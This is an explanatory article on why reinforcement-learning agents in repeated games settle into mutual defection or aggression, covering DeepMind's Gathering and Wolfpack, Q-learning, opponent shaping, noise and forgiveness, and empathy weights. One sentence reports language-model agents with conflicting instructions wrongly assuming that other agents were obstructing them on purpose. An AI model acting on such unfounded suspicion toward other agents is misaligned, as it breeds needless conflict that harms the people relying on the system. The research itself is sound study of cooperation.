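# Reinforcement-learning agents that turn hostile to their partners, and whether empathy prevents it

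## Repeated games, learning agents and hostile equilibria

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error, with a numerical reward as its only measure of success. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Their interests often partly agree and partly conflict, which makes the situation a mixed-motive game. Agents in these games can end up continually harming one another even when they would all get more reward if they stopped.

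Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, describe a simple game called Gathering, built at the AI company DeepMind. Two agents move about a small grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1, which grow back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a fixed number of frames. Hits earn no reward, but removing the rival leaves an agent alone with the apples. The agents learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly or when rivals were removed for a long time. Two agents that had both learned this typically knocked each other out in turn, and each gathered apples while the other was away.

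In the settings the team classed as social dilemmas, a peaceful pair collected more than an aggressive pair. Yet in most of those settings, an agent that stopped firing while its rival continued would have done worse, because the rival would have kept firing at it and would always have been in the way. Over 40 million training steps, the differences in aggression between settings appeared early and mostly lasted. Where learning changed the rate of fire, it almost always raised it.

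### How an agent learns, and what a learning partner changes

The vocabulary is standard, and Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, set it out plainly. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

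G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures an agent's patience. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. The Gathering agents had a default discount factor of 0.99 per step, at which a reward one hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value. At 0.9, the same reward would be worth almost nothing. In a game of uncertain length, γ can also represent the chance that another round will follow. A reward of r in every round forever has a discounted total of r/(1−γ), which the calculations below use.

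Most learning algorithms for a single agent assume a stationary environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same expected consequences, so past experience is a fair guide. A partner that also learns breaks this assumption. In Gathering, an agent that can walk safely to the apples early in training can later be hit twice on the same walk and temporarily removed from the game, even though its policy hasn't changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the general problem: an agent's expected return can change even if the rules of the environment and its own policy stay fixed, because the other agents have updated their policies. The proofs that standard algorithms settle on a good policy then no longer apply.

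The Gathering agents were independent learners. Each improved its own reward and treated the other as part of the environment, without reasoning about how the other learned. Each stored its most recent experience (100,000 steps by default) and learned from samples of it, so it was always learning partly from behaviour that its rival might already have dropped. An agent had only estimates of how much reward each action would bring in each situation, with no representation of an enemy, and those estimates came to favour firing the beam.

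### The prisoner's dilemma

Most theory about such conflicts starts from a much smaller game. Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (help the partner by giving up some of one's own payoff) or to defect (increase one's own payoff by reducing the partner's). In each cell below, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is its partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
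|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters. T = 5 is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 is the punishment for mutual defection, and S = 0 is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For repeated play, theorists also require 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

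In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

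Leibo and colleagues filled in this table for Gathering by experiment. They treated policies trained in plentiful settings as "cooperate" and policies trained in harsh settings as "defect", played them against each other in every combination, and used the average rewards for the four cells. Most of the social dilemmas they found this way were prisoner's dilemmas. They stress that the table doesn't capture how an agent in a game like Gathering must learn how to aim a beam or share an orchard at the same time as it learns whether to do so.

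### Strategies for the repeated game

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a strategy can base each move on earlier rounds. Five strategies recur in this literature. The right-hand column gives the probability that each strategy cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. Outcomes are written with the agent's own move first, using C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Strategy | Rule | After CC, CD, DC, DD |
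|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect in every round | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for ever | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but forgive a defection with probability g | 1, g, 1, g |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate first; repeat the last move after a payoff of 5 or 3, change it after 1 or 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |

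All of these strategies except always defect keep cooperating with one another until one defects. They differ in how they respond to a defection, and so in how they cope with accidental moves and how much a constant defector can gain against them. Against tit-for-tat, a constant defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every round after that. Against win-stay lose-shift, it alternates between 5 and 1, for an average of 3, which is as much as it would get from mutual cooperation.

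### Two stable outcomes in one game

Suppose the partner always defects. In each round, the agent earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Its choice doesn't affect the partner's later moves, so cooperating brings no future benefit to make up for the loss. Always defecting is therefore the best reply to itself at every discount factor γ. If both players always defect, each earns a discounted total of 1/(1−γ), a third of what each would earn if both always cooperated.

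This is the simplest hostile equilibrium, a stable pattern of mutual defection or harm in which neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, although both would gain by changing together. The definition refers only to behaviour and payoffs, so neither agent needs to bear the other any ill will.

Cooperation can be stable as well, but on a condition. Let both players use grim trigger. An agent that keeps cooperating collects R in every round. An agent that defects gets T once and, from the next round on, P for ever, because the partner will never cooperate again. Cooperation is at least as good when

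R/(1−γ) ≥ T + γP/(1−γ).

Multiplying through by (1−γ) and rearranging gives

γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

At γ = 0.9, loyalty yields 30 and betrayal 14. At γ = 0.3, loyalty yields about 4.3 and betrayal about 5.4, so the agent does better to betray. The threat is also credible, because once it is triggered both players defect for ever, and each is then making its best reply to the other. Tit-for-tat punishes more mildly, so it needs more patient agents to sustain cooperation. An agent facing it can alternate between defecting and cooperating for rewards of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and steady cooperation yields at least as much only when γ is 2/3 or higher. Cooperation based on reciprocity can prove stable "provided the shadow of the future is long enough", wrote the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran well-known computer tournaments of the repeated game, in *Citation Classic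 Commentary* (Axelrod, 1992). The argument fails if both players know which round is the last, because they will defect in that round, hence also in the round before, and so on back to the start.

From γ = 0.5 upwards, then, the same game has a peaceful equilibrium and a hostile one. If each player must choose once and for all between grim trigger and always defect, the total payoffs at γ = 0.9 are these:

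| | Partner: grim trigger | Partner: always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent: grim trigger** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **Agent: always defect** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

The repeated game is now a stag hunt, named after a fable in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, such a game has two equilibria, one of which both players prefer, and each player does best to match the other. The agent's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its partner to do. At γ = 0.9, it should try grim trigger if it thinks the chance that its partner will do the same is above 1 in 17, or about 6%. At γ = 0.6, the threshold is 50%. At γ = 0.55, where peace is still an equilibrium, it is about 69%, so an agent with no idea what its partner will do could reasonably defect, and so could its partner.

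The result does not depend on this choice of strategies. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* cites earlier work that found four types of symmetric equilibrium in the larger family of strategies that depend only on the previous round. Both players cooperate in the first type, both defect in the second, and they alternate in the third. In the fourth, both use "equalizers", strategies that fix the partner's payoff whatever the partner does.

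These conditions describe which outcomes can last once agents have reached them, not which outcome learning agents will reach. Grim trigger relies on patience, yet in Gathering, Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily. Their likely explanation is that the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, through undisturbed gathering, so a patient learner values it more. Patience favors peace if the agent has learned that its partner will retaliate, but it favors aggression if the agent has learned only that it gets more apples when a rival is gone.

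### Three reasons to defect

An observer who sees only the moves cannot tell why an agent defected, and the reason decides what would make it stop.

An agent may defect for gain, when it expects its partner to cooperate and takes T instead of R, or for protection, when it expects its partner to defect and takes P instead of S. Researchers call the two payoff differences greed (T−R, here 2) and fear (P−S, here 1). *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* notes that these labels imply no feeling or thought in the player. Other games contain only one of the two. The game of Chicken, with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, has only greed, so an agent gains by defecting on a cooperator but does better to cooperate if it is sure its partner will defect. A stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 has only fear, so an agent gains nothing by defecting on a cooperator and defects only if it doubts its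 partner. The prisoner's dilemma has both incentives. Gathering mostly does too, since an agent may fire to have the apples to itself or because a rival that it leaves alone will fire first.

A third reason to defect is to punish the partner. The agent harms its partner to change how the partner behaves later, and benefits from that change. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, punishment is easy to confuse with protection because defecting on a defector also earns more in that round (1 instead of 0). Two hypothetical partners help distinguish the motives. If the partner's behaviour is fixed and can't respond to anything, the agent has no reason to punish it, but may still defect for gain or protection. If the partner is certain to cooperate from now on, the agent has no reason to punish it or protect itself, but an agent that defects for gain will continue to do so.

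The partner rarely has such certainty. It must rely on intent inference, estimating from the agent's actions whether the agent meant to cooperate or defect. If one agent defects to protect itself and the partner reads this as greed, the partner will defend itself or retaliate, which looks to the first agent like proof that it needed the protection. The same misreading occurs in current systems. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), language-model agents with incompatible instructions quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose.

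### Three kinds of empathy

David Hume described a case of this sort in the eighteenth century, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a prisoner's dilemma with one player moving first. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart. Each could help the other with the harvest, but neither does, and both lose their crops. The farmer who speaks in Hume's text says he has no kindness for his neighbour and no confidence that the neighbour would return the favour.

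Kindness and confidence are different remedies, and the everyday word "empathy" covers both. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, draw on cognitive science for a finer division. Cognitive empathy, or perspective-taking, means working out what another agent perceives, wants or feels. Affective empathy is a coupling through which the partner's state changes the agent's own state, as when one person's distress makes another distressed. Empathic concern gives the partner's welfare weight in the agent's own objective. In an artificial agent this last kind can be a single number, the empathy weight λ:

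objective = (1−λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff.

Albarracin and colleagues built agents that combine a model of the partner with a fixed parameter λ but have no affective empathy. At λ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at λ = 1 it acts only for its partner.

The different kinds of empathy would probably affect the three reasons for defecting differently. Perspective-taking could remove a mistaken fear, because an agent that correctly sees that its partner is willing to cooperate has no need to protect itself. It would not obviously reduce greed, because it also shows the agent which partners it can safely exploit. In the experiments of Albarracin and colleagues, agents that modelled their partners but had λ = 0 did not become cooperative. Concern acts on greed directly, by making the partner's loss count against the agent's gain. But when one agent had much more concern than its partner,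 the partner exploited it by continuing to defect while it cooperated, which left it with a lasting loss. The effect of affective empathy is harder to predict from the payoffs, because it depends on what the agent does about the state it catches from its partner.

The question is which of these, if any, keeps learning agents out of a hostile equilibrium or gets them out of one, and whether an agent can have it without becoming easy to exploit.

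## How self-interested learners end in mutual defection

Two agents can reach mutual defection if each keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its own payoff. Neither needs to be suspicious, hold a grudge or have any model of the other.

### Two learners without memory

The simplest learner has a single adjustable number, its probability of cooperating, which stays the same whatever happened in earlier rounds. Let the agent cooperate with probability p and its partner with probability q. The agent's expected payoff per round is the average of the four payoffs, weighted by how often each outcome occurs:

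V = Rpq + Sp(1−q) + T(1−p)q + P(1−p)(1−q).

A gradient learner works out how V would change if p rose slightly, then moves p a small step in the direction that increases V. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call such an agent a naive learner. Its partner is taking the same kind of step at the same time, but the agent's calculation holds q fixed. The slope of V in p is

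(R−T)q + (S−P)(1−q) = −2q − (1−q) = −(1+q).

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the slope lies between −1 and −2, so the agent always lowers p. The term −2q comes from greed and the term −(1−q) from fear, as defined in the previous section. Against a partner that always cooperates, the pull towards defection comes entirely from greed. As the partner defects more, greed shrinks and fear grows, and fear exceeds greed once q falls below 1/3.

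If both agents start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating and each step is a tenth of the slope, their probabilities fall to 0.35, 0.215, 0.09 and then 0, while the expected payoff of each falls from 2.25 to 1. Yet each step would have raised the agent's own payoff if its partner had not changed. In the first step, cutting p by 0.15 adds about 0.23 to the agent's payoff and takes about 0.53 from its partner's. The partner does the same, so both end up roughly 0.3 worse off. If both always changed p together, the slope would be 3 − 2p, which is always positive, and they would climb to full cooperation. The naive learner's slope leaves out the harm to the partner, and one family of remedies accounts for it by changing the reward.

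Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, cite proofs that under certain gradient methods, two agents that can adjust only their probability of cooperating either converge on always defecting or earn on average what constant defectors earn. This happens wherever they start. Patience makes no difference either, because nothing an agent does affects its partner's later moves. Once both probabilities reach zero, the slope of each agent's expected reward is −1, so neither agent starts cooperating again unless something changes the rewards, the learning rule or what their policies can depend on.

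### What memory changes

If policies can depend on the previous round, a partner can respond to what the agent does, and cooperating may then pay. Take the choice between grim trigger and always defect from the previous section, with γ = 0.9 and total payoffs of 30, 9, 14 and 10. If the partner picks grim trigger with probability q, the slope of the agent's payoff in its own probability of picking grim trigger is

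(30−14)q + (9−10)(1−q) = 17q − 1.

This slope changes sign at q = 1/17, the threshold found earlier, so learning can lead to either of two outcomes. Each outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. In this example, the boundary between the two basins is the line on which the agents' probabilities of picking grim trigger add up to 2/17, and less than 1% of starting pairs lead to defection. With less patient agents, at γ = 0.6, the slope is 2q − 1 and half of the starting pairs lead to defection. Below γ = 0.5, all of them do.

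*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) describes a related model with the same kind of threshold. In this model, strategies spread through a population when they earn more than average. Below a critical discount rate, the population converges to defection from any starting mix that includes every strategy. Above it, a cooperative strategy becomes stable too.

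The example gives each agent a ready-made grim trigger to choose, which is why its count suggests that patient learners should nearly always cooperate. A real learner has to build its policy from separate probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. If those probabilities are random, the policy seldom responds strongly to what the partner does.

Wolfe and Plotkin's model makes the requirement exact. In each round of their game, an agent can pay a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. A strategy consists of two probabilities. Reciprocity is the chance of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, and forgiveness is the chance of cooperating after the partner has defected. Call the difference between them the agent's responsiveness. It is 1 for tit-for-tat, and 0 for always defect and always cooperate alike. Over many rounds,

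partner's rate of cooperation = partner's forgiveness + partner's responsiveness × agent's rate of cooperation.

If the agent cooperates in one more round out of a hundred, it loses an additional c and gets back b times the partner's responsiveness. Cooperating more therefore increases its reward only when the partner's responsiveness is above c/b. Otherwise the agent earns more by lowering both its reciprocity and its forgiveness.

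When b is twice c, the partner must be at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. If both of a partner's probabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, only one partner in eight meets that condition, and both agents meet it in only one pair in 64. So in nearly every pair, at least one agent initially learns to cooperate less. Agents can learn reciprocity, because two responsive agents give each other a reason to cooperate more, but only if they already reciprocate a good deal at the start.

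In their 2017 experiments, Foerster and colleagues ran 50 pairs of naive learners whose policies depended on the last round. The pairs settled into mutual defection, with an average reward of about −2 per round, the game's payoff for that outcome. These agents knew the exact slope of their own payoff. Agents that had to estimate it from play produced similar but noisier results.

The payoffs also affect which starting strategies lead to mutual defection. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) maps starting strategies to final outcomes for one learning rule. When the reward for mutual cooperation was raised to 4.5, with the other payoffs at 5, 1 and 0, only full cooperation and full defection were stable. With other payoffs, some pairs ended with one agent persistently exploiting the other, and slight differences in starting strategies changed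 the outcome near the edge of the region that leads to defection.

### An episode of Q-learning

The gradient learners so far could calculate or estimate the slope of their payoff. A Q-learning agent instead keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation, of the total discounted reward that will follow. After every round, it corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken:

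new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate).

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but with probability ε it explores by choosing at random. The Gathering agents began by choosing entirely at random, and ε then fell steadily to 0.1.

In this example, two Q-learners, A and B, treat the outcome of the last round as their situation. All their estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and they treat the opening round as if both had just defected. They explore for the first four rounds, choosing the moves below at random. Each agent's own move comes first in its labels, so "after CD" means it cooperated and its partner defected.

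| Round | Moves (A, B) | Rewards (A, B) | A's corrected estimate | B's corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D | 0, 5 | Cooperate after DD: 0 | Defect after DD: 2.5 |
| 2 | D, D | 1, 1 | Defect after CD: 0.5 | Defect after DC: 1.6 |
| 3 | D, C | 5, 0 | Defect after DD: 2.5 | Cooperate after DD: 0 |
| 4 | D, D | 1, 1 | Defect after DC: 1.6 | Defect after CD: 1.6 |

Each agent has now tried both moves after a round of mutual defection. Cooperating brought 0 and defecting brought 5, so its estimates for that situation are 0 and 2.5. If exploration now becomes rare, both agents defect in round 5 and keep defecting. Each earns only 1 per round, but its estimate for defecting still rises towards 10, the discounted value of earning 1 in every round forever. Occasional exploratory cooperation earns 0 and then leads back to mutual defection, so the estimate for cooperating rises only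 towards 9. Both estimates approach the correct values for playing against a partner that defects.

The agents can find a better outcome only by cooperating in the same round. With ε at 0.1, each cooperates by chance in 5% of rounds, so both do so about once in 400 rounds. The first time this happens, it may make cooperation seem worse. In this example, neither agent has experienced what follows mutual cooperation, so its estimates for that situation are still 0. The round counts as 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3, which pulls the estimate for cooperating down from 9 to 6.

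The order of moves in the table was unlucky, but longer exploration doesn't solve the problem. While the partner moves at random, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, and neither choice affects the partner's next move. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reports more generally that values fitted to uniformly random play correspond to always defecting.

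The same work also found that agents can escape mutual defection if their starting estimates of what they could earn are "optimistic enough". The agents begin by always defecting, but this earns less than they estimated. The estimate for defecting drops below the untested estimate for cooperating, and because the agents are copies of each other, they switch together. They pass through a policy that changes its move after a bad round and settle on win-stay lose-shift, which keeps them cooperating. In the example above, every estimate began at 0, so a steady reward of 1 raised the estimate for defecting and neither agent had reason to switch.

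Stale estimates can also favour reciprocity. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) concludes that grim trigger can be an equilibrium between two Q-learners with last-round memory. In one simulation, γ was 0.2, below the 0.4 needed for cooperation with those payoffs, so theory predicted that the agent would always defect. It learned grim trigger anyway, because some situations came up too rarely for it to correct its estimates.

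Some Q-learners leave mutual defection by luck, but they may fall back into it. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes two Q-learners that each compare an estimate for cooperating with one for defecting. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, they left defection relatively often over 10,000 periods. In one run, both switched to cooperation in period 2,120 and kept cooperating long enough to raise their estimates durably. A disorganised phase followed, in which neither move looked clearly better. It lasted so long that the estimates fell again, and the players returned to a long stretch of defection. These learners can leave mutual defection only if both switch at nearly the same time, and nothing in the learning rule makes the change permanent.

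### Gathering and Wolfpack

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues replaced the Q-learner's table with a small neural network, usually with two hidden layers of 32 units. They trained these agents on Gathering, the apple game from the previous section, and on a hunting game called Wolfpack. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and an agent could see 15 squares ahead.

The team measured aggression in Gathering by how often an agent used its beam while both agents were in play. This rate rose when apples were scarce. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents didn't learn to attack, because an agent could gather no more alone than with the other agent present.

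In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a third that plays the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set capture distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are that close. The rule models the risk that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers. Cooperation means hunting together, and defection means hunting alone. Larger group rewards and a larger capture distance led to more joint captures. Some agents learned to meet first and then chase the prey together, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner.

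Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) reports that in Gathering, agents with larger networks tagged rivals more often at every level of scarcity. The likely reason for the difference between the games is that extra capacity helped agents learn whichever behaviour was harder. In Gathering, that was tagging, because hitting a moving rival with a beam takes precise aim, while collecting apples hardly depends on the rival. In Wolfpack, it was hunting together, which requires coordination that hunting alone does not. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so the payoffs alone would not have predicted the difference.

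By contrast, agents defected less in both games when their memory could store ten times as much experience as the default. In Gathering, the extra experience helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it. In Wolfpack, it gave the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

These are old results from very small networks, so they are weak evidence of how much conflict to expect from current systems. They do show that more capable learners are not reliably more peaceful or more hostile. They offer only indirect evidence about whether agents can leave a hostile pattern. The team trained separate agents for each level of scarcity, which shows that plentiful apples can prevent aggression from developing, but not whether agents that had already learned to shoot would stop if apples became plentiful.

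### Populations that learn at different speeds

In their October 2026 study, Wolfe and Plotkin asked whether a population of equally selfish learners would do any better than two agents. They simulated 2,500 agents, each with its own probabilities of reciprocity and forgiveness, initially drawn at random. The benefit of cooperation was 1 and its cost 0.5. Every probability stayed between 0.001 and 0.999, which is equivalent to a small rate of accidental moves. At each step, every agent played all the others and then adjusted its two probabilities in the direction that most increased its own average payoff.

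None of the agents had foresight or any concern for the others. When they all had a learning rate of 0.2, the population converged to always defect, and payoffs fell almost to zero. When learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population moved to generous tit-for-tat. Agents nearly always returned cooperation and forgave about half of all defections, which gave them close to the best payoff the group could achieve.

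The two populations start out alike. Against random partners, every agent gains by lowering both its reciprocity and its forgiveness, and fast learners quickly lose both. Slow learners have hardly changed by the time most of their partners are defecting. An agent that rarely meets cooperation gains almost nothing by refusing to return it, but it still avoids a loss each time it refuses to forgive. Against a population of constant defectors, an agent's forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as its reciprocity. The slow learners therefore stop forgiving but remain ready to return cooperation, so they play close to tit-for-tat. If enough of them are left, they make cooperation more rewarding than defection, first for one another and later for the rest, and forgiveness then recovers.

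Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by switching the learning rates at the point where nobody forgave anymore. Populations that had reached this point with varied rates still went on to cooperate after switching to a sufficiently low uniform rate, while those that had reached it with a uniform rate still ended in defection after switching to varied rates. The outcome depended on how much reciprocity had survived the collapse.

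Variety in learning rates also helped populations recover from small disturbances. In 500 simulations for each condition, Wolfe and Plotkin moved a random share of 250 agents slightly away from generous tit-for-tat. Populations with varied rates always returned to full reciprocity, and those with a uniform rate never did. They also proved that agents can't return to generous tit-for-tat if they all share one strategy whose responsiveness is below c/b and learn at the same moderate rate.

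These disturbances started from cooperation. In a population that has already reached always defect, no agent has a partner responsive enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so any move towards cooperation lowers an agent's payoff, whether it learns slowly or quickly. Varied learning rates can keep a population from reaching this state, but Wolfe and Plotkin write that they "cannot create high reciprocity where none exists".

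Random noise does little to help an isolated pair. Small random changes to each update led a population with uniform rates to something like generous tit-for-tat, so the researchers tried similar noise on 1,000 pairs whose members played only each other. By step 1,240, 98.9% of the pairs had fallen below 5% cooperation, while the other 1.1% stayed near full cooperation. That share is not far from the one pair in 64 (about 1.6%) in which both agents start out responsive enough, although responsiveness changes during learning and the match may be partly luck.

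The study has other limits. Its agents use the exact slope of their payoff against the whole population, which real learners would have to estimate from a sample of encounters. An agent's strategy cannot depend on the agent's own previous move, which excludes win-stay lose-shift. Groups of 10 agents gave mixed results over much of the range of costs and benefits, and at some ratios of cost to benefit no amount of variety produced cooperation.

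Having more partners does not help every kind of learner either. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 independent deep Q-learners on networks and let each play randomly chosen neighbours for 100,000 rounds. Before each game, an agent saw its opponent's last move. On random networks with more than about a fifth of all possible links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Mutual defection was less common on sparser networks, which had longer paths between agents, probably because an agent with few neighbours soon meets the same one again, so its cooperation is more likely to be returned.

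Son and colleagues also let agents choose their partners, so they could leave a hostile partner without having to change its behaviour. Partner choice supported cooperation, but less so when agents knew their opponents' identities and saw only one past move. Mutual cooperation then fell below 30% of interactions, because defectors could pick out the agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. It rose above 50% when agents saw five or ten past moves.

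### Moving learners into the cooperative basin

Another way to change the outcome is to alter the direction of learning while the agents are still near a boundary between basins, the regions around stable equilibria where gradient learning moves the agents towards the equilibrium. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues tested this in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (May 2026). They built on an earlier proof that ordinary gradient learning converges to certain stable equilibria if it starts close enough to them. The proof doesn't establish which basin learners will enter from an arbitrary start, so the team measured how often they reached the cooperative one.

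They compared ordinary gradient learning with a form of opponent shaping, in which each update also accounts for how the agent's current policy will change what its partner learns next. They ran each method from the same 100 random seeds in a stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the share of runs that ended in cooperation, with 95% confidence intervals for the prisoner's dilemma.

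| Learning rule | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% | 8% (4–15%) |
| Adds effect on the agent's own later learning | 27% | 8% (4–15%) |
| Adds effect on the partner's learning | 42% | 32% (24–42%) |
| Adds both | 42% | 37% (28–47%) |

The improvement came from anticipating the partner's learning, since anticipating only one's own made no difference. In the stag hunt, where the researchers could map which starting points led to cooperation, the full method switched 72 of 441 points from defection to cooperation, mostly along the boundary between the two outcomes, and switched none the other way. A stronger correction switched more, and at the highest setting about 63% of starting points led to cooperation. Giving ordinary learners equally large steps did not help, so the direction of the updates mattered and not just their size.

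The correction can be temporary. In a separate stag hunt test with 80 seeds, cooperation reached 41% with a constant correction and 42.5% when the team switched it off partway through, compared with 31% for ordinary learning. If a temporary correction moves both agents across the boundary, self-interest can keep them there. Where mutual defection is stable in the same way, it is hard to leave, because the agents slide back if the correction ends too early.

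Even the best method left 63% of runs in the repeated dilemma without cooperation. The formal guarantee applies only near an equilibrium, and only if the correction points towards it, which the researchers did not measure directly. They also tried neural-network policies, with 25 seeds per method. In their version of the repeated dilemma, some runs cooperated briefly while the agents still moved almost at random, but every run ended in mutual defection, with or without the correction.

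## How a mistake or a suspicion becomes lasting retaliation

Two cooperating agents can stop cooperating because of an accident, such as a late message or a slip of a robot's gripper. The usual model of such accidents is execution noise, in which each agent's intended move has a small probability ε of turning into the other move in every round. The partner sees only the resulting move, not the intended one.

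### One error between two tit-for-tat players

Agents A and B both play tit-for-tat, so each copies the other's last move. In round 2, noise turns A's intended cooperation into a defection.

| Round | A's move | B's move | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | D (accident) | C | 5, 0 |
| 3 | C | D | 0, 5 |
| 4 | D | C | 5, 0 |
| 5 | C | D | 0, 5 |

In round 3, B copies the accidental defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting until the next mistake, and each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011) describe the same cycle starting when one player misreads a cooperative move as a defection.

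That next mistake is as likely to make things worse as better. Suppose A is about to cooperate and B is about to defect. If noise flips B's move, both cooperate and the retaliation ends. If it flips A's move, both defect, and they keep copying each other's defections until another mistake makes them alternate again.

The long-run average follows from the copying. Each move is a copy of the partner's previous move, which was itself a copy, and every copy has a chance ε of coming out wrong. In round t, the probability that an agent cooperates is

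½ × [1 + (1−2ε)ᵗ].

For any ε above 0 and below ½, the last term shrinks towards zero and leaves a probability of one half. The two moves in each round come from separate chains of copies, so they are independent. All four outcomes therefore become equally common, and each agent averages (3+0+5+1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels".

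A lower error rate only delays the decline. The probability of cooperating falls to 75% after about 34 rounds with 1% errors, and after about 346 rounds with 0.1% errors. Because the decline is gradual, agents that look further ahead lose more from errors, even though patience helps make reciprocity stable. With 1% errors, the discounted average payoff falls from 3 to 2.90 at γ = 0.9 and to 2.53 at γ = 0.99.

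Two grim-trigger players fare worse. If each move has a 1% chance of error, the chance that both moves come out as intended is 0.99², or about 98%, so the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average. Half of all pairs have had one by round 35. After the first error, both players intend to defect forever, and each earns about 1.03 per round, slightly more than 1 because they occasionally cooperate by accident.

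### Repairs and their price

Molander's remedy was to have a tit-for-tat agent sometimes cooperate after its partner defects, whatever the reason. Generous tit-for-tat does this with probability g. A larger g ends feuds sooner, but if g is too large, the partner gains by defecting.

The limit comes from a short calculation. By defecting once on a cooperator, the partner gains T−R = 2. In the next round it returns to cooperation, and the agent retaliates with probability 1−g, which costs the partner R−S = 3. For patient players, a single defection therefore doesn't pay as long as

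3(1−g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1/3.

With a patient partner, the agent can forgive up to one defection in three. The online textbook Frozen Evolution gives a similar figure, 30%, for the forgiving version of tit-for-tat that Nowak and Sigmund described in 1992. The limit is lower for less patient partners. It falls to about one in four at γ = 0.9 and to zero at γ = 2/3, where the agent must play plain tit-for-tat. With the payoffs that Wolfe and Plotkin used, the limit for patient players is one half, and their successful populations forgave about that often.

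With g = 1/3, an accident leads to two acts of retaliation on average before one of the agents forgives. But plain tit-for-tat limits a constant defector to 1 per round after the first, while generous tit-for-tat lets it earn 2.33 and earns only 0.67 itself. Molander concluded that generosity need not expose an agent to exploitation. That holds if the partner adjusts its behaviour to its payoffs, since it would earn 3 by cooperating, but not if it defects regardless.

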